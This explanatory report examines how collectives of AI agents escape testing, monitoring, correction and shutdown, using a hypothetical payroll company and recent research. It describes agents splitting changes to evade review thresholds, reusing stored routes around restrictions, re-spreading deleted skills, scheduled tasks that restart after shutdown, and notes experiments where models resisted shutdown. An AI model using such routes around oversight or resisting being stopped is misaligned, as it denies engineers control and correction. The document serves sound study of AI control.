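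In *Coordination transparency*, a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, Bohr argues that oversight designed around human decision-making fails when outcomes emerge from coordination among machines. He calls this a "governance illusion", because an interface suggests control while the agents coordinate in ways that no one can effectively intervene in. For example, the payroll company's twelve engineers might see a green light for each of the 1,000 agents, although the fault lies in how the agents work together. Bohr's argument is theoretical and applies more strongly to some methods than to others.

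### Testing before release

Engineers test a single agent by putting it in situations like those it will face in use and checking what it does. In a collective, the other agents are part of the situation, which is why the electric-car chargers described earlier could each work as designed and still destabilise the grid together.

Suppose the payroll company has a release agent and a reviewing agent. The release agent sends out any change that nobody has objected to within an hour, so that small fixes don't get stuck. The reviewing agent spends longer on riskier changes and gives every change to the tax calculation two hours. The release agent passes its tests, in which a stand-in reviewer answers within minutes. The reviewing agent passes its own tests, which measure how many faults it finds. When the two work together, neither breaks a rule, and spelling corrections go out after review,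 but the riskiest changes, those to the tax calculation, go out an hour before their review is finished.

Software engineers knew about this problem long before AI agents. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) connects it to older research on "feature interaction", in which components that work separately misbehave together. One partial remedy is combinatorial interaction testing, which looks for faults that only particular combinations trigger. Twenty on-off settings have more than a million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of every pair of settings. Such a test would catch the release fault if it paired the two agents on a tax change, but it could miss a fault that needs three agents or appears only after a week of work.

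Experiments also suggest that models that behave well on their own may not do so in a group. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) took language models that refuse harmful requests when asked directly and had one model delegate tasks to others. The models no longer refused reliably, although nobody had attacked the system. Defences applied to only one side of the delegation did not fix the problem, and some made it worse. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) studied teams of models pursuing business goals and found that the teams were more effective than single agents but less aligned.

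*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) argues that no test, however good, can determine for every agent whether it is safe. The paper counts an agent as unsafe if it ever asks its computer to run a program from some dangerous class. It constructs an agent that runs a harmless program *p* and, if *p* finishes, runs a dangerous program *q*. To predict whether this agent is safe, a test must predict whether *p* will ever finish, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

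That proof already applies to a single agent. Franco and Gershenson add that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. Real computers have limited memory and time, which makes the question computable. But the problem is then PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves all such problems in a practical time as the systems grow.

These results show that no checker can work for every possible agent, but a company can still examine one small system thoroughly or build a system simple enough to examine. Testing agents individually also helps, because it removes those that fail by themselves. To find the release fault, though, the company has to run both agents together, ideally in a full simulation of its business, and repeat the test when either agent's rules change.

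### Monitoring and logs

A single agent can be monitored quite thoroughly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, and recommends tamper-evident logs at every stage. An investigator can then read one agent's history from beginning to end.

A collective of 1,000 agents has 1,000 such histories, and their effects on each other may be what matters. Each of *n* agents can interact with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying these numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. This gives the earlier figures of 45 pairs for 10 agents and 499,500 for 1,000, an 11,100-fold increase. The number of possible groups of three grows even faster, from 120 to about 166 million.

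These are upper limits, since most agents may never interact with most others. If all 1,000 exchanged messages only with an orchestrator, there would be 1,000 links to watch. According to *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, dense connections speed up both coordination and the spread of errors, while sparse connections contain errors but make it harder for agents to correct each other. A company that wants to see more of what its agents do may therefore have to accept a slower or less adaptable collective.

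Complete logs can also be hard to understand. In a process that the same paper calls semantic drift, agents gradually change what they mean by a word as they paraphrase each other. The payroll agents might start by using "cleared" for changes that have passed their tests, and end up using it for changes that nobody has complained about. An engineer who searched the logs for uncleared changes would find none, and if she assumed the word still had its original meaning, she would wrongly conclude that every change had passed its tests.

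Members of a collective sometimes coordinate without sending messages. Termites do this through stigmergy, in which the traces one individual leaves in its surroundings guide what others do next. Sims explains that a termite colony can organise its work this way without central control or planning. Software agents can do the same through shared files. Suppose one payroll agent moves a slow test into a folder named "optional" to finish an urgent job. Other agents check that folder to see which tests they may skip, and by the evening none of them runs the test. The agents have in effect adopted a new policy, but the log contains only one moved file and several hundred routine reads. Warehouse robots could do something similar if one left a crate in an aisle and the rest changed their routes.

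The company can still keep a history of every shared file, including who changed it and who read it. It can also watch results directly, for instance by comparing what workers received with what their contracts promised, which works no matter how the agents coordinated. It can measure patterns across the group as well. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* suggests tracking how long an error takes to reach half the agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information, and for tasks that the group can do but no member can do alone.

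Bohr's own proposal moves oversight in this direction by having systems log interactions, monitor coordination live, include points where people can intervene, and stay within set boundaries. These measures could alert the engineers that many agents had stopped running a test, but someone would still have to work out why, and people have limited time for that.

### Explaining a decision

People can ask a single agent why it did something, and many language models write out their reasoning before they act. But these explanations aren't always faithful, meaning they may not match the process that produced the decision. Qi and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation can lead people to trust a system too much.

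Even when every agent in a collective explains its own behavior faithfully, the explanations can leave out the cause of what the collective did. If an engineer asks why a tax change went out at eleven o'clock, the release agent truthfully answers that nobody had objected by then, and the reviewing agent truthfully answers that it had not finished. The change went out early because the release agent waits one hour, the reviewing agent needs two, and neither has any information about the other's timing. Similarly, the voting rule, rather than any reviewer's reasons, explains why the release in the vote described earlier passes although each of the three reviewers would have stopped it.

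*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* warns that in a chain of agents, one model may accept another's explanation uncritically, so that the group builds an account that is consistent but wrong. It proposes measuring the share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the logs, but gives no figures for real systems.

Engineers can still explain a group's behaviour by experiment. They could rerun the morning with the release agent's waiting time set to three hours. If the tax changes then wait for their reviews, the engineers have found the cause without asking any agent for its reasons. Accident investigators explain plane crashes in much the same way, by reconstructing how parts that each worked as designed combined to cause a failure.

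Engineers may need many reruns to reproduce a fault, because language models don't do exactly the same thing every time. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, they need 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about as many clean runs after the repair to be reasonably confident that it is gone. They also need a saved copy of everything the agents could see that morning. If some of the agents belonged to a bank, the payroll company could not rerun them without the bank's help.

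### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is hard to assign even for one AI system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that there is no settled law on how to divide it among the company that provides a model, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it. With one system, though, these parties are at least disputing a single chain of events.

With many agents, that chain may be missing. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that each one's part can seem too small to hold anyone responsible for the result.

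Suppose a monthly payroll run normally finishes 90 seconds before the bank's deadline. Forty payroll agents each make a change that adds three seconds to the run. Together the changes add 120 seconds, so the run misses the deadline and wages arrive a day late. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies responsibility by asking how the outcome would have changed if an agent had acted differently. If any one agent had not made its change, the others would still have added 117 seconds and the wages would still have been late. Under the simplest version of this test, none of the forty agents is responsible, although together they caused the entire delay.

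Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a more refined measure in 2004. It gives each contributor a responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other contributions that someone would have to remove before this one made the difference. In the payroll example, *k* is 9 because 31 changes would miss the deadline and 30 would just meet it, so each agent's responsibility is 1/10. That seems fairer than zero, but the 40 agents' responsibilities add up to four, so they cannot be used directly as shares of a bill.

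Other definitions of responsibility can leave even larger gaps. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses two factories that each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant. If they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that no pollution occurs, since the other may release its store. If a factory is responsible only when it could have prevented the harm whatever the other did, neither is responsible, even when both pollute. Intentions may not show who is responsible either, because a group can bring about an outcome that no member intended. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this a "responsibility void" when the group should still answer for the outcome.

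When many people contribute to an outcome, human organisations usually assign responsibility through a chain of command, in which a manager answers for what her staff do. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a hierarchy of agents does not provide this accountability. The orchestrator has formal authority but sees little of how other agents reason, while an agent further down controls the action without knowing its context. Blame may then fall on a person who could not have prevented the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. At the payroll company, that person could be whichever engineer was on duty.

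Inside a single company, the problem is less serious than it sounds. An AI agent cannot pay damages, and the payroll company would normally be responsible to its customers for late wages whichever agents slowed the run. Its engineers can trace and repair the fault if they know that the forty changes together slowed the run too much.

### When the logs belong to someone else

It is harder to keep track of what a collective is doing when its agents have different owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, and none can control everything in it. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

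Suppose the payroll company's agents collect working hours from a timesheet company's agents and send payments to a bank's agents, all through a platform run by a fourth company. One month, thousands of night-shift workers are slightly underpaid. Each of the other three companies can see what its own agents did but has only part of the exchange. The fourth company has all the messages but doesn't know why the agents sent them, and it may have no duty to show anyone its logs.

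*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* explains why ordinary legal claims fit such cases badly. A negligence claim needs a sufficiently direct cause, and a chain of small failures may not qualify. A product-liability claim may need a defective component, but every agent may have worked as specified. Some harms also show up only in statistics. For example, if rounding lowers night-shift workers' pay by 0.5% on average, it may be impossible to prove this from any single payslip.

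The workers could probably still claim against their employer, because employers generally owe wages regardless of whose software calculated them. The employer could then claim against the payroll company under their contract. The process is more likely to fail when the payroll company tries to show that the bank or the timesheet company should bear part of the cost. Under federated governance, the companies can agree beforehand who keeps the logs, for how long, and who may read them after a failure. Companies whose agents meet in an open environment may have no such agreement.

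### AI supervisors inside the collective

AI supervisors may share the errors of the agents they watch. According to *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, they can also become part of the feedback loops they are meant to interrupt. The paper therefore recommends using different kinds of oversight signal, observing the same event by more than one route, and giving each supervisor separate authority. It reports no experiments, but others have since measured how often AI models make the same mistakes.

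*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because even unrelated test-takers would often choose the more tempting wrong answers. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

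Kim and colleagues then used some models to judge others. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. They underrated stronger models, because they sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. If the payroll company upgraded its working agents but not their supervisors, the supervisors might therefore reject good changes as well as approve bad ones.

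Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent evidence a group of AI judges provides. They asked each judge which of two responses was better and recorded whether it was wrong. They then calculated *ρ*, the average correlation between the errors of two judges. For *n* judges, the effective number of independent judges is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

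*ρ* is 0 when the judges' errors are independent, so every judge counts fully, and 1 when all the judges always err together, so the group counts as one. Ten judges based on five smaller models had a *ρ* of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate (91–93%), but their *ρ* was 0.56, so they counted as only about 1.4 independent judges.

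Adding more supervisors of the same kind would help little. As *n* grows, the effective number of independent supervisors approaches 1/*ρ*. When the average correlation *ρ* is 0.56, that limit is about 1.8, so even 1,000 supervisors would provide less evidence than two independent ones.

Mixing stronger and weaker models helped more. Six leading models counted as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller ones raised the figure to 3.8. The mixed group of eleven was not consistently more accurate than the three leading models, however. On one set of questions, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three. On another set, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation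 could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

A different type of AI judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated too. Its data could not separate the possible causes, which included shared training and overly literal readings of instructions. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause of the correlation in their experiments either.

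These studies tested models that judged answers, not supervisors that watched other agents work for months. Correlation could be lower for such supervisors if they see information that the workers don't, or higher if they learn from the workers' messages. The results still weaken one common reason for trusting AI supervision. Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of defence against collective harm, but expect them to be robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

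The payroll company could get more independent evidence from checks that work differently. An ordinary program that compares payments with contracts will have its own faults, but it is unlikely to share a language model's blind spots. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find where judges make the same mistakes. The twelve engineers could check a hundred actions a day themselves and see which faults all their supervisors had missed.

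## Why is a collective hard to correct or stop?

Engineers who know that something has gone wrong still have to correct how the agents behave, remove a skill the agents have learned, cut off the resources they run on, or shut them down. This is fairly easy when one company controls access to one model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it finished restoring access on July 1. Because Anthropic controlled access to the models, it could withdraw them without tracking down copies on other people's machines.

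The payroll company would have to do that if its agents had many owners. Suppose only 300 of the 1,000 agents run on the company's own servers, and banks, timesheet services and customers own the other 700 and run them on their own machines.

### Correcting behaviour

When one company runs a model, its engineers can rewrite the model's instructions or replace the model, and every later request goes to the corrected version. The payroll engineers can do this for 300 agents. For the other 700, they can only publish a correction and ask each owner to install it. Some owners will install it that day, some will spend a month testing it, and some may refuse because the old behaviour suits them. If the correction changes how agents round overtime pay, the company's agents and the bank's may calculate different amounts for thousands of payments until the last owner has installed it.

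A correction can also reach the right agents and still have no effect. Chin and colleagues list ineffective placement among the ways an intervention can fail. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes how a restriction's placement can stop being effective as agents adapt. In its example, some agents plan delivery routes, others verify them, others send out vehicles, and repair agents maintain the communication links. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes for it. Over time, the verifying agents learn to keep good routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. Deliveries speed up, and every agent stays within its role. When the supervisor next tries to close a region by withholding new routes, vehicles keep entering it on stored ones.

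In this example, a repair agent that finds a link missing treats it as a fault and builds a replacement, even if the supervisor cut the link on purpose. No agent is resisting the supervisor. Fault recovery conflicts with restriction because a system recovers by finding another path to the same result, and a restriction has to close every such path.

Han and Boyle propose a gate at the point where vehicles leave that accepts a request only if it carries a current authorisation for its region. Stored routes then do no harm, because they don't come with a current authorisation. The gate is easy to add once someone has discovered the bypass, but Han and Boyle acknowledge that foreseeing the bypass is hard and that agents may later find a way around any single gate. Their paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often real collectives outgrow their restrictions.

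### Withdrawing a skill that agents have shared

A skill may be hard to remove from agents that teach each other. Suppose the supervising software reviews only changes of more than 50 lines, and one agent learns to split long changes into short ones. If the company ran a single model, the engineers could restore a version saved before it learned the trick. In a collective, removing the trick from the agent that discovered it may achieve very little, because that agent may already have taught the others.

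In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) favour collectives whose members keep learning and share what they learn, but they warn that such agents could spread unethical or illicit abilities before people can intervene. Deleting the knowledge from some agents, or terminating those agents, may not remove what has already spread. Knowledge that an agent has merged into its model may also be hard to unlearn. Soltoggio and colleagues count it as a benefit of sharing that little knowledge is lost when some agents fail, because new agents can acquire it from the others. Sharing can restore knowledge that engineers delete on purpose in the same way.

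A simple model shows how this could work. Let *x* be the share of agents that have the skill. Each holder passes it on at a rate *b* and loses it at a rate *g*. Only agents without the skill can acquire it, and their share is 1 − *x*, so the share of holders changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *bx*(1 − *x*) − *gx*

Epidemiologists use the same equation for infections that people can catch more than once. The skill dies out only if *g* is at least *b*. Otherwise, the share of holders settles where gains equal losses, at *x* = 1 − *g*/*b*. With illustrative rates of *b* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.2 a day, it settles at 60%, or 600 of the 1,000 payroll agents.

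If the engineers delete 590 of those 600 agents and replace them with fresh ones, ten agents still have the skill, and in this model 300 have it again after about two weeks. The purge lowers *x* but doesn't change *b* or *g*, so the share climbs back towards 60%.

To remove the skill, the engineers have to change one of the rates. If they restored agents from clean copies often enough to raise *g* to 1 a day, fewer than one agent in 1,000 would have the skill after about 12 days. Raising *g* only to 0.5 would be enough in theory, but about 19 agents would still have the skill after 100 days. They could also restrict sharing until *b* fell below 0.2, but the agents would then share useful skills more slowly too.

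When the agents have many owners, the engineers control the rates for only some of them. If the engineers raise *g* to 1 a day for the 300 agents on their company's servers while it stays at 0.2 for the other 700, the number of agents with the skill settles at 400. Fifty of these are on the company's servers, because outside agents keep teaching the skill to agents the engineers have just cleaned.

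The model assumes that every agent is equally likely to learn from every other. Real agents may get most of their skills from a few well-connected ones, in which case cleaning those first would do more good. The model also ignores chance, which matters when few agents still have the skill. If only one does, and the rates are the same, the skill has about a 40% chance of dying out by luck. Finally, the model assumes that no agent rediscovers the skill and that the skill exists only inside agents. If it is in a shared file that any agent can open, deleting agents won't remove it, although deleting one file may be easier than cleaning 600 agents.

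The engineers often don't need the agents to forget what they have learned. Han and Boyle want supervisors to be able to withdraw an effect even if the agents keep the knowledge behind it. At the payroll company, the supervising software could add up all the short changes that agents make to a file in one day and review the total. Splitting a long change into short ones would then no longer avoid review, however many agents knew how to do it. This works only when the effect has to pass through a point that the engineers control, so it would not help against agents that had learned to write convincing fraudulent emails from other companies' accounts.

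### Cutting off resources

A model cannot do anything by itself. As Perez points out, a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account has to send the email. People can therefore stop the model from acting, whatever it writes, by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection. A company that pays for all the servers and issues all the passwords can do this alone.

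When there are many owners, each can cut off only what it supplies. If the payroll company revokes its passwords, the bank's agents can no longer reach the payroll, but they still have the bank's computers. A partial cut may be enough to protect the owner that makes it. During the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. Until then, the company that supplied the agents' computers did not know it had a reason to cut them off.

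Some agents have their own resources. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that operate on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain without a central owner. Special hardware lets such an agent create and seal its own cryptographic keys, so even the person who launched it cannot extract them or sign in its place. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to pay for their operation, and create successors. Programs on a blockchain can also be hard to stop. The DAO, an investment fund, ran as a program on the Ethereum network, and halting it in 2016 required a disputed change to the entire network.

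*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that pay for and extend their own operation without people as a near-term possibility, though most agents today are still programs that users launch for their own purposes. An agent with money can still be stopped, since it has to buy computing time from someone, and some of the Spore.fun agents died out under market pressure. But if hundreds of small suppliers sell computing time, no single supplier can stop the agent by refusing to serve it.

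### Sending a stop order

An engineer can shut down a single model by stopping the programs that run it. A stop order to 1,000 agents can fail in more ways, which safety engineers can look for in advance using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This method treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Its users decide which losses and hazards to prevent, map who controls what, list how each command could be unsafe, and then look for the causes.

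*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI systems. It does not cover interactions among several agents, but STPA's four kinds of unsafe command also fit an order telling the payroll agents to stop. In the table, that order is a suspension that lasts until someone lifts it.

| Failure | One company owns all 1,000 agents | Many companies own them |
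|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives a necessary order | The engineers do not notice that workers are underpaid, or they notice but dare not halt the agents before payday | Each company sees only a few of the underpayments and waits for another to act |
| Someone gives an unnecessary order | An engineer mistakes a bank holiday for a fault, and wages arrive late | One company's false alarm halts payments at all the others |
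| The order comes at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence | The engineers stop the reviewing agents first, so the release agents receive no objections and release everything in the queue | The companies stop their agents hours apart, and agents that are still running restart the others' tasks |
| The order ends too soon or lasts too long | The engineers restart the agents before removing the faulty instructions, or keep them off past payday | One company restarts early, and its agents pass the faulty instructions back to the rest |

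The most common of these may be failing to give the order. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while in cases of informational, economic or social harm, mostly nobody had clear legal authority. The incidents include deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people would fail to stop a collective.

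An unnecessary stop can be just as harmful. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A company that makes its agents very easy to stop therefore also has to make sure they check who is giving the order.

The order of shutdown matters because agents may take silence as a cue to act. The payroll company's release agents treat an hour without objections as permission. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) similarly describes a program that starts a new task when an agent stops sending it a regular signal. Whoever stops the agent has to disable that task first. Chemical plants have long had this problem, since cutting the power to a reactor can cause the leak that the operators hoped to prevent. Perez notes that the law therefore requires trained operators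 and written procedures for shutting down the plants.

Barrett and colleagues add another group of failures, in which the controller gives the right order but the system does not carry it out properly. The software used to build agents makes this quite likely. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several such products. CrewAI has time limits but no command to stop or cancel. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages continue after a cancellation. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The payroll company could still shut down its own servers, so these gaps matter most for agents that run elsewhere.

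Even an agent that stops at once may leave work behind. It may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled one for the weekend, or saved instructions that restart the job. Lu recommends that the test environment keep a record, which the agents cannot alter, of everything each agent starts or delegates. A shutdown program uses this record to cancel tasks and revoke access, and a separate program then checks whether the work has stopped. If the record is incomplete, the shutdown may miss some tasks or interrupt unrelated ones. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want any mechanism for stopping individual agents to come with reliable tracking of the sub-processes they have started elsewhere. Neither measure can reverse effects outside the system, such as payments that have already reached the wrong accounts.

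If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 1% chance of failing to stop, about ten will keep running on average, and the chance that all of them stop is about 0.004%. For a 95% chance that every agent stops, the failure rate per agent would have to be about 1 in 20,000. In the model of the shared skill, ten agents were enough to bring the skill back.

Separate owners, reused routes, shared skills, leftover tasks and badly timed orders can prevent engineers from correcting or stopping a collective even when every agent tries to obey. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, some leading models resisted shutdown in artificial situations, which shows that deliberate resistance is possible but not how common it is. An agent that did resist could exploit all of these weaknesses, for example by scheduling tasks that restart it.

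### When stopping would do too much harm

A company may have a working stop order and still not use it. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should take a system offline but are unwilling to, because the business depends on it, essential services would fail, or powerful people have invested in it. Managers who have staked their reputations on a system may also be slow to admit that it must be shut down. This obstacle is separate from the technical ones and grows with each year of reliance. It can be as serious for a single model on one company's servers as for a collective.

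Han and Boyle's formal definition makes the problem precise. For each intervention *J* that a supervisor could make, Risk(*J*) is the worst-case chance that the forbidden effect still occurs, and Service(*J*) is the amount of useful work that continues. The supervisor sets a risk ceiling *ε* and a service floor *u*. An intervention is feasible if

Risk(*J*) ≤ *ε* and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*

A total shutdown satisfies any limit on risk but fails any requirement to maintain some service. Suppose the payroll engineers want the chance of an unreviewed tax change to stay below 1%, and at least 90% of wages to arrive on time. If they leave the agents running, wages arrive on time but the risk is too high. If they stop all the agents the day before payday, the risk is gone but nobody gets paid. If these are the only options, the company can't meet both requirements, even though the off switch works.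 The same shutdown would do much less harm the day after payday, because the engineers would have almost a month to repair the system.

Stopping the AI may also come too late to prevent harm. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants would take days to recover after the agent was halted, and the population would have no other supply in the meantime. Such dependence already exists. In early September 2026, a bloom of bacteria, with no AI involved, shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

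When a collective has many owners, stopping part of it does less harm, but stopping all of it is harder. When a company withdraws a model that nobody else can supply, every user loses it at once, as happened with Anthropic's two models. If one of several payroll providers stops its agents, however, the others can carry on. Stopping the whole collective would require all the providers to act, and each would have its own customers to worry about.

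### What makes a stop feasible

A collective with one owner is the easiest to stop, because that owner can act without first persuading anyone else. Where several owners are unavoidable, they can agree beforehand on who may order a stop and how each will confirm it. Han and Boyle suggest separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it. A limited stop that the owners had approved in advance would take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, while a restart would need new evidence and independent approval. This makes sense because people often have to stop a system before they fully understand the fault. It remains an open question which partial restrictions, each covering one owner's agents, would together control the whole collective.

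A collective is easier to stop when it runs on few hosts. If all the agents run in two data centres, engineers can check every machine for remaining processes and, as a last resort, cut the power. Each additional host is another place where a copy or a scheduled task might remain.

Expiring credentials help with agents engineers have failed to find. If every agent needs a new password each hour from a server the engineers control, the engineers can stop issuing passwords, and within an hour even forgotten copies will lose access to the payroll. The copies may keep running, but they can't change anyone's wages. However, a fault in the password server would stop all 1,000 agents even though nobody intended it. Expiring credentials also work only if every system the agents use checks the passwords and rejects expired ones.

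The last requirement is a tested fallback that does not depend on the agents. Lu advises that if a service must continue, a trusted replacement should take over before the agent stops. For the payroll company, this could be an ordinary program that pays everyone the same amount as last month, with corrections later. If the program gets 95% of wages to workers on time, shutting down the agents meets the engineers' 90% floor and becomes feasible even on the day before payday. The engineers would have to test it on a few customers first. They would probably find that it still paid people who had left and paid new employees nothing, and they could fix both problems before an emergency.

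## Do AI agents already organise themselves without being told to?

AI agents already coordinate without being told to, both in experiments and in at least one serious incident. But coordination ranges from picking the same letter to dividing up several days of work, and only some forms give a group any of the seven powers. Experiments are easier to interpret because researchers know exactly what they told the agents. Real events involve more capable agents and higher stakes, but the agents' reasons for cooperating are harder to work out.

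### Agreeing on a meaningless choice

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether groups of language models would agree on a choice with no right answer. A later version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. The study used ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and each group consisted of copies of one model.

At the start, half the agents supported one option and half supported the other. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of every other agent's current choice, and asked it to choose one of the two options. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and did not see its own previous choice. The prompt did not tell it to agree with the others or offer a reward for agreeing.

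The options were letters because the models were much more likely to choose "yes" than "no", whatever the other agents chose. Letters also produced a slight bias, so the researchers swapped the labels at random between steps. Any lasting agreement therefore had to come from the agents' responses to each other.

Groups of 50 Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agents reached unanimity in all 20 runs by the time each agent had chosen about ten times. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did, and Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but did not reach it in the time allowed. In another experiment, 150 Llama agents that failed to agree split into two groups according to their choices, and the groups kept splitting in this way until they were small enough to agree. A group of 25 agents agreed quickly.

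The agents in this study held none of the seven powers. The researchers wrote the question, chose the members, decided who would choose next and ended each run. The result still matters for self-control. A collective with no leader needs some way to settle questions, and its members can do this by following the majority, even if nobody designed that method. Joint planning requires much more. Picking the same letter does not show that agents can divide up a task, keep a promise or notice each other's mistakes.

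The most capable models behaved almost the same way with all five prompt wordings that De Marzo and colleagues tried. One of these called the other agents "people" instead of "friends", a word that might have encouraged agreement.

### The majority force

The study summarises each model's tendency to follow others in a single number. Let *N*₊ be the number of agents that support the first option, *N*₋ the number that support the second, and *N* the total. The group's average opinion is

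*m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋) / *N*

If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, *m* is 0.2. The probability that the next agent also supports it is approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* is the "majority force". When *β* is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. When *m* is 0.2, an agent with a *β* of 0.5 joins the majority 55% of the time, and one with a *β* of 3 joins it 77% of the time. Each agent that joins makes *m* larger, which makes the next agent more likely to join too.

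Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the rest. De Marzo says in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that every AI model obeyed this law, "with only one number changing between them". The study's 2025 preprint reports one exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did not fit the curve and tended to go slightly against small majorities.

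Over time, the average opinion of a large group settles at a value *m*\* that satisfies

*m*\* = tanh(*βm*\*)

If *β* is below 1, the only solution is 0, so no lasting majority forms. If *β* is above 1, a majority forms, but it may not include everyone. For example, 1,000 agents with a *β* of 1.5 would settle at about 930 against 70. Different agents would dissent at different moments, and the group would almost never become unanimous.

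Unanimity requires a stronger force in a larger group. Even when all the others agree, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*). If every agent chooses once, about *Ne*^(−2*β*) of them will dissent. That number equals one when

*β* = ½ ln *N*

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from a fuller model of the fluctuations. The threshold is about 2.2 for 80 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, even a large group agrees quickly, while below it the expected time to unanimity grows exponentially with group size.

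For most of the models, *β* also falls as the group grows, so it drops below the rising threshold at what the researchers call the critical group size. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *β* was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The evidence is thinnest for the largest groups because the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents in only one simulation.

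A group larger than its critical size may still be organised. The 930 agents in the example would not be unanimous, but a majority that large could easily determine what a payroll system does. The comparison with people in the study's title is also loose, because it uses the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, about 200, rather than a measurement of how many people could agree on a letter.

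All ten models date from 2023 and 2024. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, generally had larger critical sizes, so current models can probably agree in larger groups. But a trend based on a few old models is not enough to predict the exact size.

Researchers also disagree about why large groups fail. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the test with six models and argues that the limit is perceptual. When three-quarters of the agents supported one option, the models followed them at every group size. Only small majorities became harder to detect as the list grew longer, and a group that starts evenly split has to form a small majority before it can agree. De Marzo and colleagues, however, found no major differences in how the models handled simple counting tasks of different lengths, and they link the weaker force to the social setting of the prompt.

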